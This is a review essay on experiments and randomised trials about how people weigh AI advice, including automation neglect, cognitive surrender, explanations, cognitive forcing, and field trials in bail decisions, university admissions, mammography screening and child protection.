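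A negative average also doesn't mean that a clinic should remove its doctors. The average compares the doctor and AI together with whichever of them turned out to be better alone, and the clinic may not know in advance which one that is. If it wrongly guessed that the AI was better, its decisions could be worse than those the two would have made together.

### What radiologists did with an AI's estimates

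Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated how people go wrong with a particular piece of advice, which averages can't show. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance of various diseases in past patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Some radiologists assessed the same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

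Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored each estimate against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident but got worse when it was uncertain. Someone who combined information correctly would never expect to do worse with more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would produce this pattern. They found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came partly from the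 same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a smudge on the scan and puts the chance at 40%, which multiplies the odds by six. The AI also estimates 40%, based on the same smudge. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 80%. Even if she gives the AI half the weight she gives herself, she will arrive at 62%. In a clinic that treats above 50%, either mistake would lead her to treat a patient she would correctly have left untreated without the AI.

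Agarwal and colleagues show that if people only underweighted the AI's advice, it would still help them, though less than it could. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can make the advice harmful. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect, the tendency to underweight AI advice, so this mistake isn't limited to radiologists.

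Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases went to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its output, and few went to a radiologist with AI assistance. A hospital could let the AI diagnose the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to radiologists without showing them its estimate. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, no such rule is guaranteed to work, so the hospital would have to check the rule against its own patients.

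The recommendation depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, the same calculation would result in many more patients being assigned to a radiologist with AI. It may be worth testing whether training can correct the double counting before giving up on AI assistance, particularly as the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

### Cognitive surrender

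The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but people who consult a chatbot often seem to give it too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

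Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a confident explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

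The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

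In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Only participants who consulted the chatbot could be affected, so the drop among them was about 27 points. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers.

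The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. Of these, those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of questions right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, but they still did much worse on those questions than they did without the chatbot.

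Following the chatbot was less foolish than the word "surrender" implies. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot got 51% correct, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for those without access. On these figures, a chatbot that was right only 37% of the time would still have left them slightly better off. Most had presumably used chatbots before and found them reliable on short puzzles. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

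The chatbot did not, however, help the participants who received payment and feedback, who averaged 63% with it and 64% without it. A source that is wrong half the time is much less useful to people who are trying hard and can do the task.

The experiments don't show whether people who adopted a wrong answer had checked it. Some may have noticed a problem and deferred anyway (the strong form of automation bias), and others may not have checked at all. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and in the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

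### Moral advice from language models

People can't check moral advice against a known answer, as they can with a puzzle about the price of a ball, so they might look more closely at the reasons behind it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using three studies of everyday moral dilemmas.

In the first experiment, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but changed their judgements just as much in response to either. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and its persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they thought it was. The third varied the reasons the model gave. Giving good reasons made the model no more persuasive than giving none, though patently absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

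Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each response if it seems good enough. This weakens the case that a chatbot's moral reasons protect its users from deferring, since a reason helps only if people weigh it. However, the result has another possible explanation. If a chatbot tells a man to confess to a friend that he broke her vase, he may immediately think of the reasons himself. He would change his mind just as much without an explanation, but he wouldn't be deferring. Asking participants to justify their new judgements afterwards would help to distinguish deference from this kind of independent reasoning.

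### Cadets and the public

Training might make people better at refusing bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

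In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

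The figures for rejecting correct advice are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number the design would produce if they counted all the easier rounds with AI advice, about 524 and 1,560. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, many of the people counted as rejecting its advice actually agreed with it.

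That problem wouldn't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. They were better at the task, so wrong advice would have contradicted their first answers more often and given them more opportunities to be misled. But their skill might explain the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to insist on her first answer. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

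(They also say that the early reports of analysts rushing through Lavender's targets were probably incorrect. In their account, the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.)

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The players in the trust game showed algorithm appreciation, since they were swayed by the AI label but not the expert one.

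Researchers find both aversion to AI advice and reliance on it, partly because they measure different things. What people say about AI is a poor guide to what they do with its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, so a survey alone would have shown only aversion.

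People's trust also depends on what the AI advises. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, reports that people particularly distrust utilitarian AI advisers, which recommend whatever has the best overall results even if someone is harmed. But Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, describes an experiment in which people often preferred an AI's answers to moral dilemmas over those written by humans. These findings are compatible, since people can like a well-written answer without wanting a machine as an adviser.

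Researchers also use different standards of comparison. Suppose accuracy warrants a weight of 0.8 for an AI's advice and 0.4 for a human adviser's, and a doctor gives them 0.6 and 0.4. She shows appreciation by one standard, because she gives the AI more weight than the human, and aversion by the other, because she gives the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants. A hospital should care mainly about the gap between 0.6 and 0.8, because giving the AI too little weight leads to more wrong diagnoses.

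The situation can make the same person more or less willing to follow AI advice. The cadets had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had thought about the question. People may also reject an algorithm to keep control. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants run competing firms that sold the same product. Some could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and others could take its recommendations and override them. More people adopted the algorithm when they could override it, so being able to refuse advice can make people more willing to accept it in the first place.

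Adoption fell in both groups as they gained experience, which may have been rational. The algorithm tried to keep prices high, and customers bought from the cheaper firm, so a participant could take the whole market for a round by undercutting the algorithm's price. Many did, and by the final game prices were lower than among participants who had no algorithm. Some participants were overriding the algorithm to make more money, so a count of overrides alone could overstate aversion to algorithms.

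### What the experiments leave out

Participants risk very little. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks, and misidentifying an aircraft hurt nobody. People may not be more careful even when their lives depend on it. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. High stakes also tend to come with stress and time pressure, which can make it harder to check anything.

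Many participants are also new to the task, or answer online questions for small payments. In the 2026 meta-analysis, such crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. An experienced doctor might reject bad advice that a crowdworker would accept, just as the cadets rejected bad advice more often than the public did. But expertise didn't prevent the radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, so results from novices can't simply be dismissed.

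Researchers often set the AI's error rate themselves. Shaw and Nave had their chatbot give wrong answers about half the time so that they could observe enough mistakes. If a chatbot was wrong only 2% of the time and people behaved as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy would rise from 46% to 70%. But people might behave differently with a more accurate chatbot. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better system could therefore cause fewer mistakes overall, but the person checking its output could be more likely to miss each one that remains.

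Most experiments are also too short for people to learn when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most designs lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Experience can also make people more accepting of advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that after a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

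## Experiments on explanations, timing and other aids to refusal

Someone who can't tell which of an AI system's recommendations are wrong gains little from the power to refuse them. Designers have tried to help by showing people the reasons for a recommendation, making them answer before they see it, or changing what the system displays. Researchers usually judge these aids by overreliance, the share of the system's wrong answers that people accept. Overreliance can't be the only test, because an aid that made people reject every answer would reduce it to zero.

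### Explanations that persuade

In this research, an explanation is anything a system shows to justify a particular output. It may highlight the words in a review or the regions of a scan that most affected the output, show similar past cases, or give a written rationale. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system produced the output. Suppose a system classifies a patient as ill because of a hospital label in the corner of the scan. A faithful explanation would highlight the label, so the doctor would know to ignore the result, whereas an unfaithful one might highlight the lung and lead her to trust the diagnosis.

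An explanation can also persuade people even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. An AI model chose the answers, but the researchers knew of no automated method that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them condensed explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and made up supporting arguments for the wrong ones. Participants who read these learned nothing about why the AI had chosen its answer.

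In earlier studies that found explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and gave them an AI about as accurate as they were. When judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. With an explanation added, the figure was 88%. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

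### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth checking. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a line marking the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

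The line made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, where following a line is much quicker than searching for the exit. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

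Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. If the AI is right four times out of five, someone who always follows it loses one bonus in five. Checking every maze perfectly would therefore earn them an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate. At the lower rate it would earn them only a fifth of a cent more, so it's understandable if they don't check.

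The mazes suited explanations unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. But a highlight on a scan shows only where the system found its evidence, and a wrong diagnosis may come with a highlight in a sensible place. A doctor can look at the highlight in a second and still not know whether the diagnosis is right.

### Rationales from language models

Language models can now write a fluent rationale for almost any answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people who receive AI advice. In their first study, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in patterns of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw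 the answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

In two further studies, Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and gave each aid to 20 people. On the visual puzzles, people who read rationales corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 38%. This difference could be due to chance. On LSAT questions, the rationales did much better.

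| What people saw with LSAT questions | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The two tasks may have differed because of the effort needed to check the explanations. A reader can compare a written argument with a short written question, but to check a description of shapes she has to match each phrase to the picture. The expert rationales were the ones Bansal and colleagues had used, so how someone writes a rationale seems to matter too.

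These results need repeating with more people. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one is probably a copying error. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that reading a model's analysis improved people's answers overall, but some participants said they had changed their answer because they saw the analysis as an expert source. Others may have switched because the analysis stressed something that could go wrong. Links to sources seem more useful because they give readers something to check that the model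 didn't write. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on a language model, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers.

### Answering first and waiting

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. For example, they may have to record their own answer first or wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs reduced overreliance. But people also followed less of the AI's correct advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs also take time. For a reviewer with 60 cases a day, a one-minute wait on each adds up to an hour.

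Answering first could help because people who are already confident in a view are harder to sway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models changed participants' beliefs 89% of the time when their initial confidence was low and 44% when it was high. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. But a doctor who is confidently wrong will also resist good advice. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that recording an answer anchors people to it and leaves them to make sense of the AI's output afterwards instead of using it in their own reasoning.

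Even so, asking a doctor for her answer before she sees the system's gives the hospital a record of her independent judgment. If she always ends up agreeing with the system, the hospital can check whether she would have agreed anyway. If the correct answer later becomes known, it can also count how often changing her mind helped.

Designs that make people think about AI advice don't ensure that they find its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such designs for AI-generated plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People generally judged the faulty work less accurately than the sound work. Those who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking did worse, perhaps because they were more willing to give a bad plan the benefit of the doubt.

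### Confidence and counterarguments

A confidence score takes much less time to read than a rationale, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments it helped just as much. It can also help people decide what to check. In the main study, the AI made eight mistakes on 50 beer reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 would have halved the work and missed one mistake. But a score can mark an answer as doubtful without identifying the right one, and on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, showing probabilities didn't improve accuracy.

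Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. Accuracy was 60.5% when people made every final decision. The calculation used existing answers, so it still needs a test on new cases. The rule would also protect accuracy by taking away the person's power to refuse when the AI was confident.

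Designers can instead put doubt into the answer itself. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model when its answers include first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people who searched with a language model worked faster than those using traditional search but relied too much on it when it was wrong. Colour-coded highlighting helped them detect errors and had no effect on the other outcomes the researchers measured. This result is unusually good, because most aids that reduce overreliance slow people down or are less popular with them.

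An AI system can also give reasons against its own recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested a version of an AI that gave reasons for its second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve. Holmberg and colleagues describe two designs that go further. One presents evidence for and against each option and recommends none. The other, called a reflection machine, asks people questions about their own reasoning.

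A system that argues against the user's answer is riskier, because the user may find its argument convincing whether or not it is right. In the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, reliance fell to about chance level (21%) only when participants started out very confident and received feedback that the model was unhelpful. A system designed to play devil's advocate would need to make clear to users that it always takes the other side.

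### Direct answers and later errors

Most of these experiments are short, but an aid may also change how people behave months later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola describes his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's deliberation. This reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the AI later gave incorrect guidance.

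Spatola's article, written for policymakers, gives no sample or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how large the danger is. If the finding holds up, staff might catch most of an AI tool's errors in the first month but fewer later, and an agency that tests only in that month could miss the decline. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

### Showing facts without a recommendation

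An AI system could show people the relevant facts without making a recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested something close to this with people checking factual claims on which an AI was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own judgement was right and didn't affect their accuracy when it was wrong. Other kinds of help led people to rely too much on the AI, so the harm when it was wrong offset the benefits when it was right.

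Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, developed a mathematical theory of software that reads a whole file and shows a person a few facts from it, without making a recommendation. The facts it picks can differ from case to case. Because the person never sees a verdict, mild null deference is built into the software. She can also check the facts against the file, whereas a language model's summary might contain invented ones.

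How much a doctor learns from facts selected by software depends on whether she understands how the software chose them. Suppose a file contains 100 test results, each with an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, and a doctor has time to read ten. The software shows her the first ten abnormal results in the file. A naive doctor, in Guo and Spiess's terms, assumes that each of the other 90 still has a 20% chance of being abnormal. A sophisticated doctor knows the selection rule, so if the tenth abnormal result is on line 50, she can infer that the other 40 results up to that line are normal. Guo and Spiess's formulas give the approximate total squared error in each doctor's beliefs about the file.

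| What the doctor sees | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 |
| The same ten results for every patient | 14.4 |
| The first ten abnormal results, naive doctor | 9.6 |
| The first ten abnormal results, sophisticated doctor | 8.0 |

A rule designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones. Suppose half of patients have a mild complication and, independently, half have a serious one, and the software can show only one of the two results. It shows the result for the mild complication if the patient has exactly one complication, and the result for the serious one otherwise. A doctor who knows this rule can always work out both results, but one who doesn't has to guess about the serious complication in half of her patients. The software could have shown her that result every time. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, since under any rule a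 sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one.

A simulation with 1,521 homes around Minneapolis tested the idea. Showing a simulated naive reader up to ten well-chosen facts about each home cut her error by more than half, and ten such facts were better than all 43. More facts can hurt because a naive reader also uses each one to guess at whatever she can't see, and some of those guesses are wrong.

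No people took part, and the software had a large advantage: it had access to each home's value, as reported by the owner, and selected facts partly because they would lead the reader towards that value. A hospital's software wouldn't have the correct diagnosis. If it selected facts that supported its own mistaken estimate, the doctor could reach the wrong answer even though every fact was true. She might also be less suspicious than usual, because she hadn't been given a recommendation.

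### Feeling informed

People's opinions of an aid are a poor guide to whether it helps them refuse bad advice. On Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions, 63% of people found the AI useful when it gave expert explanations adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. *Is That Clear?* notes that designs that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance even though users rate them less favourably. Sometimes the most popular aid is also the most effective, as the language model's rationales were on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions. But a company that chose its design by surveying users could easily end up with one that mainly makes them feel informed.

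The aids that have best protected people's ability to refuse advice gave them something they could quickly check against the case itself, such as a route through a maze, a piece of evidence or an argument about a short text. Confidence scores can help people decide where to spend their time. Highlights and rationales that people can't check are more likely to raise their confidence than their accuracy. Forcing people to think first reduces overreliance but also makes them reject some good advice, so an agency should measure both effects before it adopts such a design.

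## Randomised trials in courts, clinics and admissions offices

In most laboratory experiments on AI advice, a wrong answer harms nobody. A few courts, clinics and public agencies have let researchers run randomised trials on real cases, in which chance determines what AI input the staff receive. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, any difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the AI input.

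### Scores that barely moved decisions

During the pandemic, a highly selective American university made standardised tests optional while applications were rising. To help its admissions officers decide which files needed attention first, it introduced a program trained on past decisions to estimate each applicant's chance of admission. Officers saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 10, with each score covering a tenth (a decile) of applicants. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

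*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) used the program to study predictive multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models each predict 90 of 100 decisions correctly but get a different ten wrong. For those 20 applicants, the prediction depends on which model the university happened to choose, and if officers simply follow the prediction, so does their admission.

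Giving some applicants scores that the researchers knew were too low would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way, one from one year of applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate and gave the same average score, but they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles, on average two deciles apart. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

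Showing the higher score instead of the lower one made little difference to admissions. Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those with the higher score displayed and 4.0% of those with the lower score displayed. The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the average effect was slightly negative.

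Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but an effect of that size could still matter to applicants. When the university admits 4% of a group, one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously while recognising that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same thing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The university admitted high scorers more often, but this would have happened even if no officer had looked at a score, because the models had learned to predict the university's decisions.

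The result also doesn't show that the officers decided well. An officer who chose applicants at random would pass the same test, because no score could influence her. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so Lee and colleagues chose a measure that doesn't need one. Both models learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions were unfair to some applicants, both models might give those applicants low scores, and swapping one model for the other wouldn't reveal whether those scores influenced the officers.

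Every applicant in that experiment had a score, so it also can't show what would happen without one. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate three risks: that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these risks into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases before one judge, who saw the assessment in a random half of the cases.

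| Share of cases | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond, formula recommended cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash, formula recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge followed the formula's recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. The assessment seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

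To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then didn't. The first kind of mistake cannot be observed directly, because once the judge requires cash, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare how often judges make that mistake with and without the assessment. Suppose 80% of people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If 60% of the group receive one and behave well when the judge has no assessment, and 62% do when the judge has it, then 20% must have faced unnecessary cash bail without the assessment and 18% with it. The difference is two points whatever the true figure is, as long as it is the same in both groups.

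By this measure, the assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. An early analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), offers tentative evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. These opposite effects could partly cancel out in an average.

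The formula never decided a case by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. Even so, they found that following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts about each person.

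Whether the judge did better than the formula depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly outperformed the formula only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't turn up. For violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. The formula didn't clearly outperform the judge at any ratio tested. Part of the formula's harshness was a policy choice, because it reflected how much risk the county was willing to tolerate. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, and a more lenient version might have come closer to the judge's performance.

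These results come from one judge and one fairly simple score, but they are not unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Replacing one of two readers

The largest of these trials reduced people's work instead of giving them more advice. In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

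The system replaced the second radiologist for most women and augmented the remaining reading, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and could disagree with the system's marks. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If double reading means two readings per woman, a 44% cut implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one.

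The main test was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that the system missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

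The trial met its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That matches the raw numbers but overstates the evidence for the AI, because the rates amount to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The trial does show that dropping most second readings didn't lead to many more missed cancers.

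Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so AI increased detection without raising the false-positive rate. Combined with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

The AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that the next round would have caught, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating them would not help the women. The interval cancers in the AI group were less often aggressive or advanced, which is encouraging, but results from later rounds are needed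 to tell how many of the extra detections helped.

MASAI introduced the sorting and marking of mammograms together, so it is also unclear which part of the system was responsible. Sorting might have mattered more, since showing radiologists an AI's estimates didn't improve their average accuracy in the laboratory experiment with chest X-rays. MASAI also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI, so it can't show how much would have been lost by dropping the second reader without adding AI.

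### A score that redirected attention

American child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. In the county that Grimon and Mills (2025) studied in *Better Together?*, teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning and have minutes to decide whether to investigate each report. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families. The score used past records to predict whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

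Children whose teams could see the score later had 29% fewer injury-related hospitalisations, a drop of six percentage points. The teams investigated the same share of families with the score as without it, so they must have been better at choosing which families to investigate when they had it.

Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote during their meetings. When teams had the score, they paid more attention to what the caller had just reported, to all the children in the family and to which adult had custody. The score already summarised the family's history, which probably left them more time for everything else. The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so that cannot explain the gains, which were concentrated in complicated cases.

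This resembles mild null deference, although nobody told the teams to practise it. The score helped mostly by leading people to evidence they could assess for themselves. A researcher who measured only how far decisions moved towards the score might have concluded that the score was useless.

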